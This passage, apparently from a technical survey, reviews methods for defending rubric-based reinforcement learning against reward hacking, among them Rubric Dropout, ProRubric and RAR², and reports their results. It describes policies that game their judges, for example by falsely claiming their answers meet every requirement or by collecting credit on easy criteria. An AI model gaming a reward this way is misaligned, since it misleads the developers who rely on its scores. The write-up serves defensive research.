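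A single model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. If it gets a fact about a disease wrong, it is unlikely to attack the rubric with the false claim or to recognise that claim as a failure. The defence requires several rounds of model calls for each prompt, though these happen only once and more than half of the prompts stopped early. The reward is still a list of written criteria, so it is as easy to read and adjust as before. It may be easier to apply, since each criterion has to state the facts a judge needs. With the weaker GPT-4o mini as the judge, repairs raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 63.4% to 71.5%.

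### Finding faulty criteria

Developers can also inspect a rubric for known faults. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, derived a taxonomy of nine faults from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The summary is clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | Invoice totals must be correct, but the judge has no answer key |
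| Non-atomic | One item covers accuracy, brevity and style together |
| Missing criteria | Nobody checks for the subject line that the prompt requested |
| Rigid | The answer must use one software library when others would do |
| Redundant | Separate points for clear writing and for being easy to understand |
| Hackable | Points for listing ten advantages, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | A haiku needs academic citations |
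| Miscalibrated weighting | The filename earns 5 points and the main recommendation 1 |

Non-atomic criteria were a common source of false credit in the Scale AI runs.

To detect faults, Aich and colleagues compute 17 measures of a rubric. One of them, the content validity ratio, comes from personnel psychology. A panel of $N$ experts votes on whether a criterion is essential, and if $n$ say yes, the ratio is

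$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 0.6 with four votes out of five and −0.6 with one. The five "experts" are all roles played by GPT-5.5, so the whole panel can make the same mistakes.

By this panel's votes, 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. Across all 60 rubrics in the study, an answer that failed only the lowest-weighted essential criterion would still keep 95% of the score on average. This is hard to avoid in long rubrics, since failing one of 20 equally weighted criteria leaves 95% of the score.

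The researchers then inserted faults into copies of the 60 rubrics and trained a classifier on the resulting changes in the 17 measures. In 75.0% of cases, the classifier correctly identified which of eight faults they had inserted. Claude Opus 4.8, which was asked to name the fault directly, was right in 56.7%. The classifier had an advantage because it used the difference between each faulty rubric and its clean original, which a developer wouldn't have. Opus was given only one version and also had to recognise rubrics with no inserted fault. It did so just 18% of the time, so developers who used it for screening would get many false alarms.

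This study didn't include a policy, so it can't show that fixing these faults reduces gaming. The measures look most useful for choosing which rubrics a person should read before training.

### Changing the rubric during training

Fixes made in advance can block only the exploits that a person or model anticipated, whereas a dynamic rubric can be updated during training in response to what the policy writes. In online rubric elicitation, described by Yang and colleagues, a model compares the policy's current answers with reference answers and turns the differences into new criteria. Other methods train a rubric generator alongside the policy. The rubrics used to train Dr Tulu, a research agent, also evolved during training.

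Some policies began to claim that their answers met every requirement, although nobody had planted that bias. Comparing such answers with references that make no such claims could reveal the habit, and a new criterion could then penalise it. A judge using a fixed rubric would keep giving credit for the claims.

Yang and colleagues object that methods which write criteria during training adapt only to behaviour the policy has already produced. By then, training may have reinforced that behaviour. Writing the criteria also takes extra model calls, which delay training. RubricArmor avoids this delay.

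The larger drawback is probably reduced interpretability. If the criteria change at step 200, a score of 0.7 at step 300 doesn't mean what it meant at step 100, and a rising reward no longer shows improvement, even by the training judge's own standard. To explain an old score, a developer needs the rubric used at that step. New criteria also reduce the relative weights of existing ones, so the balance between accuracy and completeness can shift unintentionally. Measuring progress then requires a fixed rubric and a separate judge. A model that both writes new criteria and judges responses may overlook the exploits it rewards.

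### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* computes each reward from a random subset of the rubric's criteria, without changing the rubric itself. At a dropout rate of 50%, each step ignores about half of the criteria but keeps at least three. All answers to one prompt share the same subset, which keeps GRPO's comparisons within the group fair. The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no additional judging.

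On average, dropping criteria shrinks every answer's lead over its group by the same proportion, which GRPO's normalisation undoes. The dropout matters because it makes some leads less dependable than others. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the variance of an answer's lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict minus the group's average verdict. Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria that contribute 1 point each. At 50% dropout, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the answer that relies on one criterion and 1 for the other. Tricks that satisfy one criterion should therefore be harder to learn than broad improvements. The paper offers this as intuition, not as an established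 mechanism.

The experiments used GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. These models come from different companies, which makes shared errors less likely. Without dropout, the reference score of an 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. This table gives averages over steps 400 to 600. False credit is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the reference judge rejected.

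| Dropout rate | Medicine: reference score | Medicine: false credit | Science: reference score | Science: false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4% | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| 30% | 29.2 | 38.9% | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| 50% | 30.1 | 37.2% | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak with 50% dropout, compared with 21.5 without. Stopping training early would have helped more, since the science policy without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the late average with dropout. But finding that peak requires regular grading by a reference judge that costs about 20 times as much as the training judge, so dropout is most useful to someone who can't afford those checks.

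Almost every result comes from a single run, and in the one setting that was repeated, the gain disappeared. For a 4-billion-parameter medical policy, 50% dropout raised the reference score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with dropout scored 23.1. Too much dropout also hurts, as the larger medical policy scored 27.7 at 60%, slightly worse than with no dropout.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout as a defence. If four criteria reward the same thing and each drops out half the time, all four are absent in only one step in 16 on average. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the whole group is absent about half the time. It raised reference scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the same medical setting, where the comparison uses the worse of the two ordinary dropout runs. Averaging both runs of each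 method reduces that gain to less than 1 point.

Developers can still read the rubric and its weights and log the full score, but to explain the reward an answer actually received, they also need to know which criteria counted at that step. A vital safety criterion drops out as often as any other. The paper suggests exempting such criteria but doesn't test this.

### Requiring criteria to hold together

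ProRubric, the method from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, targets the trade that a weighted sum allows, in which easy criteria make up for a missed essential one. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. For an urgent medical question, these might be ruling out danger, working out the cause and deciding what to do next. The model rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that fails the whole group. During training, the judge gives one verdict per group:

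$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k\, s_k}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 only if everything in group $k$ holds and its failure clause doesn't apply, and $W_k$ is the sum of the absolute weights in the group.

In the painkiller example, answer A met all three desired criteria but made a false claim, while answer B gave only the correct dose, and both scored 10/15. Suppose the correct dose and the absence of false claims form one group worth 10, and the other two criteria form a group worth 5. A then fails the first group and scores 5/15, while B still scores 10/15. The group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by passing another.

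#### The reversal under three judges

ByteDance's Doubao-mini supplied the training reward. Three other judges scored the 4-billion-parameter policies for appropriateness, using physician-written criteria that were absent from training:

| Judge | Untrained | Weighted sum | ProRubric | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 | 38% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 | 31% |
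| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 | 74% |

Scores from all three judges show that training on the weighted sum made the answers less appropriate and that ProRubric recovered only part of the loss. The size of the loss varies by judge. When scored by Doubao-lite, which belongs to the training judge's family, the weighted sum raised coverage by 17.7 points and lowered appropriateness by 8.2. When scored by DeepSeek, it raised coverage by 5.5 points and lowered appropriateness by 28.1. A developer who checked the policy with a model from the training judge's family would have seen a large gain in coverage and a modest loss of appropriateness.

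Training also made the two judges disagree more. The share of the physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite accepted and DeepSeek rejected rose from 27.5% before training to 44% to 46% after training on the weighted sum. This is consistent with the policy having learned to exploit weaknesses that the Doubao models share. DeepSeek's verdicts are imperfect too, with a macro F1 of 0.62 against physicians' labels, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

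DeepSeek also wrote ProRubric's groups, which could have biased DeepSeek's scores in the method's favour. When Doubao-lite wrote the groups instead, the DeepSeek score was 38.1, compared with 39.8 in the matching run with DeepSeek's groups, so this possible bias doesn't explain most of the gain.

#### What ProRubric adds to simpler remedies

In medicine, ProRubric did no better than one overall rating on the original rubric. In science, it recovered 7.5 of the 11.2 points lost, more than twice as much as an overall rating did. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards thorough answers, it scored 61.1, slightly below the weighted sum's 62.9. The researchers didn't measure how much the longer group descriptions add to the cost of judging.

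A stronger penalty on drift from the starting model worked well with ProRubric. With the penalty set to 0.01, the policy scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, losing about half of its coverage gain but recovering most of the lost appropriateness. With a weighted sum instead of ProRubric, the same penalty gave 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage. At 0.04, both policies stayed close to the starting model and learned little.

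A policy fine-tuned only to imitate published answers, each the best of six samples by rubric score, had the highest appropriateness score in the study, 66.3. It scored well above the untrained model and matched ProRubric on HealthBench. However, the 8-billion-parameter version lost 12.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, while policies trained with rubric rewards gained about seven.

ProRubric's grouped reward is easier to skim, but when the "what to do next" group fails, a reader can't tell which requirement caused it. Raising the weight of one criterion also raises the weight of everything grouped with it. An overall rating is even harder to diagnose and adjust, since it has no component scores or weights.

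### Discarding verdicts that don't repeat

Judges don't always give the same answer the same score. In *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra graded 100 fixed answers four times each, and 24 of them got a different total at least once. In GRPO, a random difference between two answers' scores has the same effect as a real one. The paper's method, also called RAR², repeats each verdict and removes a criterion from the reward if the differences it shows between answers may be mostly noise.

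For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers and the judge checks every criterion five times on each. A Beta–Binomial model treats each answer as having its own probability of passing a criterion. These probabilities vary between answers according to a Beta distribution, and the number of passes in $K$ attempts then follows a binomial distribution. The parameter that matters is $\phi$, the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer. It is 1 if the judge always repeats itself, and 0 if two verdicts on one answer agree no more often than verdicts on different answers. The reliability of an average of $K$ verdicts is

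$$\rho_K = \frac{K\phi}{1+(K-1)\phi}$$

This is the share of the variation in average verdicts that comes from lasting differences between answers. With five verdicts, it is 2.5/3, or 0.83, when $\phi = 0.5$ and 0.36 when $\phi = 0.1$.

Suppose four answers pass a criterion 5, 4, 1 and 0 times out of five. The variances give an estimated $\phi$ of about 0.67 and a reliability of 0.91, so the criterion clearly separates good answers from bad ones. If the answers instead pass 3, 2, 3 and 2 times, the differences are no larger than chance would produce, and both estimates are 0.

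These estimates are rough for small groups, so RAR² calculates how probable each value of $\phi$ is given the counts, starting from a prior that favours low values. It keeps a criterion if $\rho_5$ has at least a 55% probability of being 0.5 or higher. It always keeps criteria with a weight of at least 8, positive or negative, and those with too little evidence.

#### Results and limits

On HealthBench, a 4-billion-parameter policy scored 49.7 when trained with RAR² and 46.2 when trained with a baseline that averages the repeated verdicts and keeps every criterion. For a 30-billion-parameter policy, the scores were 74.3 and 69.7. These are averages over three runs, but GPT-OSS-120B was the judge in both training and testing, so any error that training exploited would also raise the test score.

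Blind comparisons by human experts are much better evidence. On 100 HealthBench questions, the experts preferred the smaller RAR² policy's answer 72 times and the other policy's 9 times. On 100 finance and law questions from PRBench, the count was 79 to 18. None of the other defences here has been tested this way.

Yin and colleagues also report that the training signal's agreement with experts on PRBench rose from 72.2% to 95.9%. Filtering can't account for the whole rise, because RAR² dropped only about 15% of the verdicts, while mistaken passes and failures fell by 26 percentage points. Something else in the comparison must have differed, perhaps how the experts labelled the items, so I would rely on the blind comparisons instead.

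RAR² removes criteria that get unstable verdicts, but it misses verdicts that are consistently wrong. If a judge gives credit for self-praise every time, its verdicts are stable and the criterion stays. The RAR² experiments also showed that consistency doesn't ensure accuracy. Turning off random sampling made the judge's verdicts more consistent, but its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than with high reasoning effort.

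The method is also sensitive to its threshold. On HealthBench, the smaller policy scored 46.7 at a threshold of 0.40, 49.7 at 0.55 and 44.6 at 0.70. The score at 0.70 was worse than the score from keeping every criterion. A developer with a different judge will probably need to tune the threshold.

RAR² needs five times as many verdicts as ordinary rubric training. Running the judge calls in parallel kept the increase in training time below 3%, but that is relative to a baseline that also averaged repeated verdicts. The judge ran on 16 GPUs, twice as many as the smaller policy needed for training.

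The filter has one advantage over the other defences for interpretability, because its log lists criteria that the judge can't apply consistently. These are good candidates for rewriting. The drawback is that changing a filtered criterion's weight has no effect while the criterion is out of the reward, unless the new weight is large enough to protect it from the filter.

### Why the gains can't be ranked

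ProRubric and Rubric Dropout have the most similar setups. Both trained Qwen3 policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts from RubricHub and tested them on HealthBench. But they used different training judges, reference judges and parts of the benchmark, so a gain of 10.8 points in one and 2.0 in the other doesn't show which defence is better. RubricArmor and RAR² differ from these two in their training prompts as well.

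POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, had opposite effects in two of the studies. It lowered the medical reference score from 28.2 to 27.0 in the Rubric Dropout experiments, but raised the smaller policy's HealthBench score from 46.2 to 47.7 in the RAR² experiments.

The choice of test judge may explain part of the difference in results, because the test judge was independent of the training judge only in the first case. It can't explain all of it, since the training judge in the Rubric Dropout experiments also scored POW3R slightly lower. Those experiments used a simplified version of POW3R and a single run, and the policies, judges and test questions also differed. A defence that works in one setting may therefore fail in another, so a developer would need to test it with their own policy and a judge from a different family.
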